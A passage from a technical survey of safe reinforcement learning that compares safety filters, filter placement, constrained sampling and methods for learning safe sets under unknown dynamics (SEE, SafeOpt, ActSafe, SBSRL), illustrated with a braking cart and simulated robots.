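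After the first second, the cart is at 3.8 metres and 4.4 m/s, instead of the 4 metres and 4 m/s the model predicted. Even brakes of 2 m/s² would need 4.84 metres to stop the cart from 4.4 m/s, so the filter can no longer find a safe input. The sensor readings reveal the model's error too late to prevent the collision.

The controller commanded −2 and the brakes delivered −1.6, both within the permitted range of −2 to 2. The input constraint held at every step, but the state constraint failed.

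With these brakes, the state (9 m, 6 m/s) is already outside the true kernel, but the filter can also take the cart out of the kernel from a state inside it. At 10 metres from the wall and 5 m/s, the cart needs 7.8 metres to stop, with more than 2 metres to spare. If the learner proposes coasting, the filter applies −0.4, the gentlest braking that the model considers safe. One second later the cart is 5.2 metres from the wall, moving at 4.6 m/s, and needs 6.6 metres to stop.

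An engineer who had assumed braking of 1.6 m/s² would have avoided both collisions. If the brakes had actually delivered 2 m/s², the filter would only have been too cautious. Underestimating the brakes is therefore safer, but the engineer still needs data to support the lower figure.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Oh and colleagues assume that the learner trains through the filter, and results differ if the learner ignores it. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, studied filters that use projection, replacing each unsafe input with the closest safe one. They pointed out that the closest safe input is not always the best one.

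For example, suppose a vehicle controls its forward acceleration a and its sideways acceleration s. In some state, a learner estimates that an input reduces reward by a² + 4(a + s)², so its first choice is a = 0 and s = 0. If safety requires a ≤ −1, the closest safe input is a = −1 with s = 0, which reduces reward by 5. Braking and steering together, with a = −1 and s = 1, would reduce it by only 1.

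Gros and colleagues recommend directly choosing the safe input with the lowest estimated cost, and they prove that this gives the best safe policy if the estimates are correct for safe inputs. It also needs no estimates for unsafe inputs, which the learner has no data about because the system never applies them. Training through the filter also solves the problem, because the learner observes a cost of 5 when it proposes (0, 0) and a cost of 1 when it proposes (−1, 1), so it learns to propose (−1, 1).

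Gros and colleagues did not work out how much reward projection can cost. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give a bound on the loss for filters in general:

loss ≤ √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that a single choice of input can raise or lower the expected total reward, and δ measures how much the filter changes the policy's choices in the worst state (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions). The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400, although a learner that earns between 0 and 1 per step can collect at most 100 in total. For a Gaussian policy with projection, δ is infinite because the filter concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set.

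### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Designers who train with a filter can make it part of the environment or the last layer of the policy. In the first case, as in the theorem, the learner records the input it proposed and treats the correction as part of the system's response. In the second, as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, the learner records the corrected input and sends gradients back through the filter. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared the two placements for projection filters in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They assume that the safe action set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so each proposed input has exactly one closest safe input.

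With either placement of the filter, the policy proposes an input, the filter corrects it, and the system responds. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest attainable reward is therefore the same for both. For algorithms such as A2C, which draw inputs at random and estimate only the value of states, they prove that each parameter update is also identical.

The placements differ for algorithms with deterministic policies. These algorithms train a critic, which estimates the total reward that follows each input, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This adjustment fails when many proposals have the same effect. At 10 metres and 5 m/s, the filter turns every proposal between −0.4 and 2 into −0.4. If the best input is −1 and the policy proposes 1, lowering the proposal slightly, for example to 0.9, doesn't change what the cart does.

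With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic is flat over this whole range, so its gradient is zero. With the filter in the policy, the critic slopes towards harder braking at −0.4. But the filter's output does not change with the proposal, so backpropagation through the filter multiplies the gradient by zero. In both cases, the policy receives no signal to brake harder.

With several inputs, only part of the gradient vanishes. Gros and colleagues had already derived the exact correction for projection. If the safe set has flat sides, the correction keeps the part of the gradient that runs along the side and removes the part that points across it. At a corner, where several sides meet, it may remove the whole gradient.

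Markgraf and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient there is exactly zero. A learned critic is never completely accurate, and its errors can leave some slope where it should be flat, which may be enough to keep the policy changing.

Designers can restore the missing signal by penalizing the distance between the proposal and the corrected input. When the filter is part of the environment, they subtract w(u − φ(x, u))² from the reward, where w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 1.96 for a proposal of 1 and 1.69 for a proposal of 0.9, so the learner now earns more reward by moving its proposals towards the safe range. In principle this does not lower the best attainable reward, because a policy that proposes only safe inputs incurs no penalty.

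When the filter is part of the policy, designers can add the same squared distance to the training loss. This penalty covers only the current step, and it pulls a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can move proposals into the set's interior.

They tested these remedies with TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the mean total reward over seven training runs, with the best result among four weights for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

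| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked better on three of the four tasks. With remedies, putting it in the policy scored best on three and came close on the quadrotor. These differences are uncertain, since results varied widely between runs and each remedy had four chances to do well. The penalty weight w also matters a great deal. On the pendulum, a penalty with w = 2 lowered the environment placement's score from −11.5 to −45.5.

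Without a remedy, the two placements gave exactly the same results for A2C, which matches the proof. Differentiating through the filter made training with TD3 about 4 to 12 times slower. Leaving the filter in the environment therefore seems the better default, unless the extra reward is worth the extra computing time.

Penalties can also make the policy less dependent on the filter. On the quadrotor task with the filter in the environment, the filter corrected the TD3 policy about 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest one. This is useful if the filter might be wrong, since a policy that rarely proposes unsafe inputs leaves fewer for the filter to miss.

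### Drawing only safe inputs

A learner can avoid the many-to-one problem by proposing only safe inputs. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) does this with truncated distributions like those described earlier for input constraints, but here the limits are those of the safe action set, which changes with the state. To draw from a truncated distribution, the controller can sample the original one until it gets a safe input.

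If the safe inputs form an interval, a Beta distribution is more convenient. For the cart at 10 metres and 5 m/s, the controller draws y between 0 and 1 and applies u = −2 + 1.6y, which always lies between −2 and −0.4.

Suttle and colleagues prove that their learner is safe throughout training and that its parameters converge to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum. The proof assumes that the safe action set is known and that its size never falls below some positive minimum. The cart's exact safe action set does not meet the second condition. At 9 metres and 6 m/s, full braking is the only safe input, so there is no interval to draw from. An engineer could use a slightly smaller set of states, computed for brakes of 1.5 m/s². Because the real brakes reach 2 m/s², every input from −2 to −1.5 is safe in every state of that set. This reduces performance a little,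 but it meets the condition, so the convergence proof applies.

Suttle and colleagues trained a simulated quadcopter to fly to a goal, comparing a truncated Beta policy with a Gaussian policy whose actions passed through a projection filter. Both were safe throughout training. When an obstacle stood between the start and the goal, only the Beta policy learned to reach the goal. The Gaussian policy succeeded when the obstacle was out of the way or absent. Suttle and colleagues suspect that the projected learner was still learning to solve the task as if there were no obstacle. The two policies differed in both their distribution and their way of enforcing safety, so the experiment cannot show which of these explains the result.

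Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm keeps its convergence guarantee under projection if the filter is perfect and the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. The earlier claim by Suttle and colleagues, that projection destroys any convergence guarantee of the underlying algorithm, is therefore too strong. But the guarantee that survives covers only the limit of endless training, so the learner may still fail to find its way around an obstacle in the time available.

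### Averaging two policies

Engineers sometimes combine several policies by averaging their outputs. This preserves an input constraint if the permitted set U is convex. For example, the average of two accelerations between −2 and 2 is also between −2 and 2. If the controller can only choose −2, 0 or 2, averaging can fail, because the average of −2 and 0 is −1, which is not permitted.

Averaging the inputs of two safe policies can break a state constraint even if U is convex. Suppose a vehicle that cannot brake is 20 metres from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. It can accelerate sideways at up to 1 m/s² in either direction, and it chooses a new value every second. It will reach the obstacle in two seconds, and to miss it, it must have moved at least 1 metre to either side by then. One policy swerves fully left and another fully right, and either would move the vehicle 2 metres. The average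 of their inputs is zero, which sends the vehicle straight ahead. After one second of this, even a full swerve moves it only 0.5 metres in the second that remains, so it hits the obstacle.

The safe action set at the start contains the sideways accelerations from −1 to −1/3 and from 1/3 to 1, with a gap between them. The cart's safe inputs always form a single interval that starts at full braking, so averaging two safe policies for the cart is safe. In general, averaging preserves a state constraint if both policies choose from the safe action set and that set is convex in every state.

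The same gap arises when a filter is applied to a policy with several possible plans. Jun and Joa tested this on a simulated car that could park in any of four places and whose learned policy gave a probability to each of four plans. In 50 of the 100 test scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. A filter that followed only the most likely plan kept the car safe but never parked it in those 50 scenarios. Jun and Joa's filter looks for a permitted path that has high probability under the four plans combined. This favours a path close to one of the plans over an average of them to which the policy gives low probability. With this filter, the car parked in 98 or 99 of the 100 scenarios, depending on how far ahead the filter planned, and never collided.

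### Switching between policies

A controller can also switch policies at any step. This never violates a fixed input constraint, because each policy obeys the constraint in every state. Switching can violate a state constraint, however, even if each policy would be safe on its own from the starting state.

Suppose the cart starts 14 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. A gentle policy brakes at 1 m/s² and stops after 8 metres. A fast policy accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, which leaves the cart 9 metres from the wall at 6 m/s, and then brakes fully and stops at the wall. Both policies are safe from this start. But if the controller switches from the fast policy to the gentle one after the first second, the cart needs 18 metres to stop and has only 9.

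Switching at any time, from any starting state in the kernel, is safe only if both policies are safe from every state in the kernel. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy is safe from all these states exactly when it chooses only safe inputs in each of them. If both policies do this, the system stays in the kernel at every step, whichever policy is in control. If either policy does not, using it can lead to a violation from at least one state in the kernel.

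Learning is a form of switching, since every update replaces the policy. With a perfect filter, every new policy is safe from any starting state in the kernel, so the learner can update even while the cart is moving.

Replacing the filter during training can be unsafe even if each filter keeps the system in its own control-invariant set, because the system may be in a state that only the old set contains. The switch is safe if the new set contains the old one, or if the engineer waits until the system is in both sets.

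### The guarantees compared

The theorem also applies to a fixed input constraint. The safe action set is then U in every state, so clipping is a perfect filter and safety does not depend on the dynamics or the starting state. In the table, an approximate safe action set is valid if every input it allows actually leads to a permitted state where the set allows at least one input.

| Guarantee | Fixed input constraint | State constraint, exact safe action set | State constraint, approximate safe action set |
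|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint holds throughout training, whatever the policy | Yes | Yes, from any start in the kernel | Only if the set is valid and allows an input at the start |
| It still holds if the dynamics change | Yes | Not in general | Only if the set stays valid |
| Proofs of convergence carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the set stays fixed and always allows an input |
| The best policy that meets the constraint is available to the learner | Yes | Yes | Only if the set allows every input that this policy uses |
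| The constraint survives averaging | If U is convex | If the set is convex in every state | If the set is valid, and convex in every state |
| The constraint survives switching at any step | Yes | If both policies always choose from the set | If both policies always choose from the same valid set |

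## Learning the safe set when the dynamics are unknown

A set of safe inputs protects the cart only if it is valid for the real machine. When nobody knows the dynamics, the learner has to work out this set from data, which it can collect only where it already knows how to stay safe.

### What a learner needs to know in advance

A fixed input constraint avoids this problem because clipping keeps the policy's output between −2 and 2 m/s² whatever the dynamics are. Whether the cart satisfies the wall constraint depends on the dynamics from the first step. If the motor is wired backwards, a command to brake speeds the cart up, and if the track slopes, the cart may roll towards the wall when a = 0. When the model is completely unknown, even the first input may be unsafe, and Yang and colleagues call safe exploration "almost impossible" in that case.

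Methods for safe learning usually assume a starting point from which the learner can already stay safe, and a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change from one state or input to the next. Some environments have no such starting point.

Suppose engineers know everything about the cart except exactly how strong its brakes are. At full strength, they slow it by between 1 and 2 m/s². If the cart is 10 metres from the wall at 4 m/s and brakes fully, then a second later it is between 6.5 and 7 metres away, moving at between 2 and 3 m/s. Yang and colleagues call this an uncertain model. For each state and input, it gives a set of possible next states. The model is well-calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. They use sets instead of probabilities because they want the constraint to hold even in unlikely cases.

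They then define a feasible zone, a set of state-input pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint. It works like the control constraints described earlier, but it has to hold for every next state the model allows. A more precise model allows fewer next states, so the largest feasible zone is bigger. With brakes of unknown strength, the cart needs 8 metres to be sure of stopping from 4 m/s. If engineers knew the brakes delivered 2 m/s², it would need only 4 metres.

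### How the zone grows

If the brakes are equally strong at all speeds, the cart can brake once from 2 m/s, well away from the wall, and the measured deceleration gives the stopping distance from any speed. But if braking strength can vary arbitrarily with speed, a test at 2 m/s provides no information about braking at 6 m/s.

Suppose engineers know that braking strength changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed, and tests at speeds up to 2 m/s show a steady deceleration of 2 m/s². At 6 m/s the brakes must deliver at least 1.6 m/s², and the cart can stop from that speed within 10.1 metres. Wherever it has that much room, it can drive at 6 m/s, measure the braking at that speed and use the result to plan for higher speeds.

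Yang and colleagues prove that a safe learner can enlarge its feasible zone only by drawing conclusions about state-action pairs it has never tried. Let Z be the largest feasible zone under the current model. New data can enlarge Z only if the updated model rules out some next state that the old model allowed for a pair outside Z. If the update ruled out nothing outside Z, any addition to the zone would already have been feasible under the old model, so Z would not have been the largest zone. Since all the data come from inside Z, the learner has to use them to infer what happens outside it.

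It can do this if the dynamics are continuous in some known way. The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that for any two state-input pairs z₁ and z₂,

|f(z₁) − f(z₂)| ≤ L · |z₁ − z₂|

If two state-action pairs z₁ and z₂ are a distance d apart, their next states are at most Ld apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. After measuring the next state for z₁, the learner can rule out every next state for z₂ that is more than Ld from the measured one.

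### Alternating between zone and model

Yang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), which repeats two steps. The first step computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. It uses the elimination procedure from earlier, but keeps a pair only if it also keeps all of the pair's possible next states.

In the second step, the learner measures every pair in the zone and keeps only its true next state in the model. For pairs outside the zone, the algorithm should delete every next state that does not fit any L-Lipschitz function consistent with the rest of the model. Finding exactly these states is NP-hard, so in practice Yang and colleagues use a faster test. It deletes a next state if, for some other pair, none of the remaining next states is close enough to it for the Lipschitz bound to hold. This test never deletes the true next state,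 but it may keep false ones that an exact method would delete.

The model never becomes less precise from one round to the next, and the zone never shrinks, so with finitely many states and inputs the process must end. Yang and colleagues call the end point an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest for the model and the model is the most precise that data from the zone can support.

The equilibrium zone can be smaller than the true kernel. A state-action pair just outside the zone may be safe even though data from inside the zone cannot rule out a false next state that would lead to a violation. The true kernel may also have separate parts, such as the areas on either side of an obstacle that a vehicle cannot pass. A learner that expands the zone from its edge will probably find only the part where it started.

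Yang and colleagues tested SEE in simulation on a double integrator much like the cart, with whole-number states and inputs from −2 to 2. The position had to stay between −20 and 20 and the velocity between −15 and 15. At the start, the model allowed every next state within 2 of the true one, except in a small region around rest where it was exact. The table shows how much of the true zone the algorithm found, with one setting changed at a time.

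| Setting | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L = 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Initial uncertainty of 10 instead of 2 | 11 | 100% |
| Model exact only at rest with zero input | 1 | 0.04% |
| L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |

Results on this task depended heavily on the size of the starting region and the assumed Lipschitz constant L, and hardly at all on the initial uncertainty outside that region. The drop between L = 1.90 and L = 2.00 probably comes from the whole-number grid. For neighbouring pairs, L = 1.90 rules out a next state two steps away from the measured one, while L = 2.00 allows it. A finer grid might make the change more gradual, but the learner would still do worse if L were overestimated.

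SEE found less of the true zone on a simulated pendulum, stopping after 14 rounds with 52%. Yang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the equilibrium and how much from the approximate test. Raising L from 3 to 4 reduced the share found to 8.6%. On a unicycle that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle, SEE found 96% in 10 rounds without needing a region where the model was exact. It began with states beyond the obstacle, where the unicycle was already heading away. No violations occurred on any of the three tasks.

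These results leave engineers who do not know L with a difficult choice. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. But the learner cannot safely detect when the estimate is too low, because data from inside the zone cannot confirm how fast the dynamics change outside it. An engineer would need a physical basis for the bound, such as the known properties of the brakes.

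### Growing a region of attraction

SEE needs exact measurements and a finite number of states. An earlier method, from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), handles continuous states and noisy measurements, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The dynamics have two parts, f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u). The function h is a known approximate model, perhaps from textbook physics, and g is its unknown error. The learner models the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every point. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on a covariance function, which the engineer chooses in advance to express how smoothly the error varies. (Researchers call this function a kernel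 too, but it has nothing to do with the viability kernel.)

The model is well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β · σ(x, u)

for all states and inputs, throughout learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues give a formula for a sufficiently large β:

β = B + 4s · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s is the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information about g that the number of measurements taken so far could provide. B is an upper bound on how large and irregular g is, measured relative to the covariance function. The engineer has to supply B, as with the Lipschitz constant.

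To decide which states are safe, the method looks for a region of attraction, made up of the states where a Lyapunov function v is at most some level c. As before, the policy must reduce v at every step there. The learner cannot calculate v at the true next state, but it can calculate an upper bound:

v⁺(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v · β · σ(x, u)

L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. If v⁺(x, π(x)) is below v(x), then v decreases even in the worst case the model allows.

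A computer cannot check this in infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and adds a margin. Suppose no state is further than τ from a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes v by at most L_v · τ. The policy's input changes by at most L_π · τ, so the state and input together change by at most (1 + L_π) · τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and the value of v there by at most L_v times that. The condition on the grid is therefore

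v⁺(x, π(x)) < v(x) − [L_v · L_f · (1 + L_π) + L_v] · τ

If all three constants are 1 and τ = 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. Very close to the resting point, v is already smaller than 0.03, so it cannot fall by that much and the check fails. The method relies there on an initial policy that engineers already know to be stable.

The policy has to reduce v throughout the region, but an exploratory input can increase it for one step if v is still at most c in the next state, since the policy can bring the system back from there. In state x, the learner may try any input u with v⁺(x, u) ≤ c, which gives it a safe action set calculated from data. As measurements reduce σ, v⁺ falls and the set can grow. The learner chooses the pair (x, u) it is most uncertain about, measures the next state, updates the model, and then looks for a policy with a larger region. Berkenkamp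 adds that for a constraint such as the cart's wall, c must stay below the smallest value v takes at any forbidden state.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the true region of attraction. They also compare the learner with an ideal learner that has the same starting set and Lipschitz constants but knows the effect of each safe input on v to within ε. They prove that, after finitely many measurements, the learner can certify a region at least as large as the ideal learner can. Halving ε raises the bound on the number of measurements at least fourfold.

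The second result assumes that the learner can measure at any safe state it chooses. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not be able to reach some of those states. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that, because of this assumption, the method needs a simulator and does not suit ordinary learning on a running system.

### The pendulum with a weak motor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the method on the task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The motor's torque was limited, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum was bound to fall. Holding a pendulum of mass m and length l still at an angle ψ from upright takes a torque of m·g·l·sin ψ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A motor that can supply only half of m·g·l can hold the pendulum up to 30 degrees from upright, and if the pendulum comes to rest at a larger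 angle, it will fall. More data cannot extend the safe region past this limit, because the limit comes from the input constraint.

The learner's prior model assumed too small a mass and ignored friction. The best policy for that model pushed too weakly, so it was stable only in a small region. Starting from there, the learner collected 50 data points and trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The certified region grew considerably and remained inside the true one. The policy performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

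This version lacks some of the guarantees of the one in the proof. Finding the policy with the largest region is intractable, so the software improves the policy by gradient descent and then checks how large a region it can certify. If the region shrinks, the learner can go back to the previous policy. This keeps the safety guarantee but gives up the guarantee of full exploration. Berkenkamp and colleagues also set β to 2 because the β from the formula was too cautious. With this value, the check is reliable with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

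### Trying only policies inferred to be safe

An input constraint holds during learning because every policy in the class obeys it. A designer can treat a state constraint similarly by allowing only parameter values that the learner has already inferred to be safe. In his thesis, Berkenkamp does this by extending the SafeOpt algorithm to handle several constraints.

SafeOpt tests parameters θ on the real machine without modelling the dynamics. Each trial gives noisy measurements of performance, J(θ), and of one or more safety functions, cᵢ(θ), which must not be negative. For the cart, c(θ) could be the smallest distance to the wall during the trial. The learner fits a Gaussian process to each function and tries θ only if the lower confidence bound on every cᵢ(θ) is at least zero. It starts with parameters that engineers know to be safe.

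Among the safe parameters, the algorithm considers those that might be the best and those that might show further parameters to be safe. It tries whichever of these it is most uncertain about. Berkenkamp proves that, with high probability, no trial violates a constraint, and that after a finite number of trials the algorithm comes within a chosen error of the best parameters it could have reached safely.

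As before, safety depends on how well the model predicts what it has not seen. Suppose the cart starts at rest 11 metres from the wall and should stop 1 metre from it, with the policy a = k₁(d − 1) − v, clipped to the range from −2 to 2. With k₁ = 0.3, the cart never comes closer than 1 metre. With k₁ = 0.5, it overshoots slightly and comes within 0.65 metres. With k₁ = 0.7, it would end up 1.5 metres past the wall, because it would need to brake harder than the limit allows, but a straight line through the first two results predicts that it would stay 0.3 metres away. The first two trials give no sign of this sudden change, so the covariance function has to allow for such changes from the start. Berkenkamp sets it before the experiments and does not adjust it during them, because fitting it to the data as they arrive could make the confidence bounds too narrow.

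Berkenkamp tried the algorithm on a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move 1 metre sideways within five seconds. In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned two gains of a simple controller. The search range deliberately included gains that would have caused a crash. The safety constraint was that performance should not fall much below that of the initial gains. In 30 trials, the algorithm improved the controller without breaking the constraint.

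The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller and again based safety on performance alone, this time measured by how closely the quadrotor followed its target position. Aggressive settings scored well on this measure, but they also amplified sensor noise, and the quadrotor crashed. Berkenkamp then limited its rotation rate to 0.5 radians per second, and the learner stopped short of the dangerous settings. SafeOpt can enforce only the constraints that the designer specifies, and in this experiment a constraint on performance was not enough to keep the quadrotor safe.

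In later trials, the quadrotor flew in a circle with a radius of 1 metre. After learning at 1 m/s, SafeOpt used the same data to estimate which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds, working up to 1.8 m/s. The aggressive settings that were best at 1 m/s were unsafe at higher speeds. SafeOpt assesses a policy's safety for a particular task, from a particular starting state, over the length of a trial.

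The algorithm also becomes impractical with more than a few parameters, for the same reason that a grid does with many state variables. Even the pendulum's small neural network had more than 1,000 weights. For this reason, As and colleagues consider SafeOpt and similar methods limited to simple controllers with a handful of gains.

### ActSafe

The ActSafe algorithm handles larger policies by learning a model of the dynamics and using it to evaluate each policy. The model can simulate a policy with millions of parameters as easily as one with two, so the learner no longer needs to map the parameter space.

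The constraint in ActSafe is on expected total cost. A designer might assign a cost of 1 to each collision and set a budget for the average cost of an episode. For a policy π, the learner calculates the highest expected cost under any dynamics that are still plausible, given the data:

P(π) = max over plausible f of J_c(π, f)

J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of an episode if the dynamics are f. In the simplest version, the learner may run π only if P(π) is within the budget.

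ActSafe works in two stages. For a set number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that should visit the states and inputs where the model is most uncertain. Then it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. As and colleagues separate the stages because a learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

The assumptions are much like those of Berkenkamp and colleagues: Lipschitz dynamics, a bound on how irregular the dynamics are, and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The noise must also be Gaussian. Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the learner eventually comes within a chosen error of the best policy it can safely reach. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the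 sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound is useful for showing that learning will eventually succeed, but not for planning an experiment.

In simulations by As and colleagues, ActSafe did far better than the bound. Using Gaussian process models, it ran for ten episodes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, and incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that used only the model's mean prediction and ignored its uncertainty did incur costs, so accounting for uncertainty was evidently necessary. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward than the unsafe methods.

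ActSafe also applies the same idea to simulated robots that learn from camera images. It replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and uses the disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty. Nobody has proved that this measure is well-calibrated. An untrained network cannot reliably predict which actions are safe, so the robots first collected data for 200,000 steps during which violations did not count. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated constraints much less often than the methods it was compared with, but it still violated them sometimes. The image-based version therefore reduces violations during most of learning but does not guarantee safety from the first step.

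### Sampling possible dynamics

Even with a Gaussian process, ActSafe's proof does not cover its software. The algorithm in the proof requires finding the worst case among infinitely many plausible dynamics, which is generally intractable, so the software approximates it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) replaces the infinite set with a finite number of samples.

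The SBSRL method draws M random functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts, each a complete guess at the dynamics. As data arrive, the learner adjusts any guess that falls outside the confidence bounds. It runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget under all M guesses. The policy is also safe on the real system if at least one guess is within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics and the budget reduction is large enough to cover that difference.

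The proof needs enough guesses to make a close one likely. To have such a guess with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where n is the number of state variables, B is again the bound on irregularity, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the chance that a random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Suppose this chance is about 1.8% (φ = 4), B = 1 and δ = 0.05. With two state variables, as for a pendulum, the formula requires about 24,000 guesses. With four, as for a pole on a cart, it requires about 200 million.

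Realistic values of ζ make matters worse. The required reduction in the budget is

ζ · √n · T² · C / σ

for episodes of T steps, a maximum cost of C per step and noise with standard deviation σ. This reduction must be smaller than the amount by which the initial policy is sure to stay under the budget. If that amount is 1, and T = 100, C = 1, n = 4 and σ = 0.01, then ζ must be below 0.0000005. Very few random functions come that close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound on M as conservative and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The software now follows the same procedure as the algorithm in the proof, but with too few samples for the guarantee to apply.

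ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes, whereas SBSRL always maximizes reward but requires each policy to visit states and inputs with at least a certain total uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one in the safe region connected to the starting policies. As with SEE, the learner may miss a better policy in a separate safe region, because reaching it would require passing through unsafe policies.

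In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five runs and achieved nearly optimal rewards. A version that checked only the mean prediction violated the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

Vignola and colleagues then used the method on a real remote-controlled race car, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres, and its controller acted 60 times a second. Delays in the motors and sensors made the car hard to predict, so the learner used the last five measurements, a total of 45 numbers. It began with a model and policy trained on recordings of the car. In three runs, it improved on the initial policy and kept the cost within the limit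 throughout. A version that used the ensemble's average had higher costs during training.

The method limits only the expected total kinetic energy the car loses in collisions with the tyres during an episode, so the car may still hit them. It also assumes every episode starts afresh, so on real hardware someone has to put the car back at the start each time.

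## Certain, probable and average safety

Researchers call all the methods described so far safe, but their guarantees differ in strength. A perfect filter makes violations impossible, confidence bounds on learned dynamics make them unlikely, and ActSafe and SBSRL only keep an expected cost within a budget.

### Four claims

Suppose a run lasts T steps, and each step spent outside the permitted set X costs 1. An engineer who calls the system safe may be making any of four claims:

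- Certain: xₜ is in X at every step of every run that the noise could produce.
- Almost sure: P(xₜ is in X for all t) = 1.
- Probable: P(xₜ is in X for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Average: E[c(x₁) + … + c(x_T)] ≤ B, where c(x) is the cost of state x and B is a budget.

Certain safety implies almost sure safety, which implies the other two for any δ and any budget. The first two differ only in events that are possible but have probability zero. Suppose the strength of the cart's brakes varies continuously between 1.6 and 2 m/s² from stop to stop, and touching the wall counts as a violation. A cart that starts braking at 6 m/s, 11.25 metres from the wall, touches it only if the brakes deliver exactly 1.6 m/s². This difference hardly matters in practice. Another advantage of certain safety is that, to prove it, the engineer needs to know only how weak the brakes can be, not how often each strength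 occurs.

Probable and average safety each imply only a loose version of the other. A violating run has a cost of at most T, so if the probability of a violating run is at most δ, the expected cost is at most δT. With δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000 steps, that bound is 10. A violating run also has a cost of at least 1, so if the expected cost is within a budget B, the probability of a violating run is at most B. A budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9, but a budget of 1 or more guarantees nothing about that probability. A budget of zero gives almost sure safety for the T steps.

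Testing alone cannot establish certain or almost sure safety. A system that violates its constraint in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a violation.

An input constraint can be guaranteed with certainty, because the proof for clipping applies to each command separately and involves no probabilities. A state constraint can also be guaranteed with certainty if the noise has a known bound and the engineer plans for the worst case, for example by assuming that the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 1.6 m/s². For stochastic systems in general, however, Berkenkamp considers it impossible to make any deterministic statement about safety.

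### Noise without a bound

Suppose the cart must stay in a corridor 6 metres long, and every second a random jolt shifts it by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Even if the controller can put the cart anywhere before each jolt, the best place is the middle, where a jolt has a 0.27% chance of exceeding 3 metres and pushing the cart out. The chance of still being in the corridor after T jolts is therefore at most 0.9973ᵀ, which is 7% after 1,000 jolts and tends to zero.

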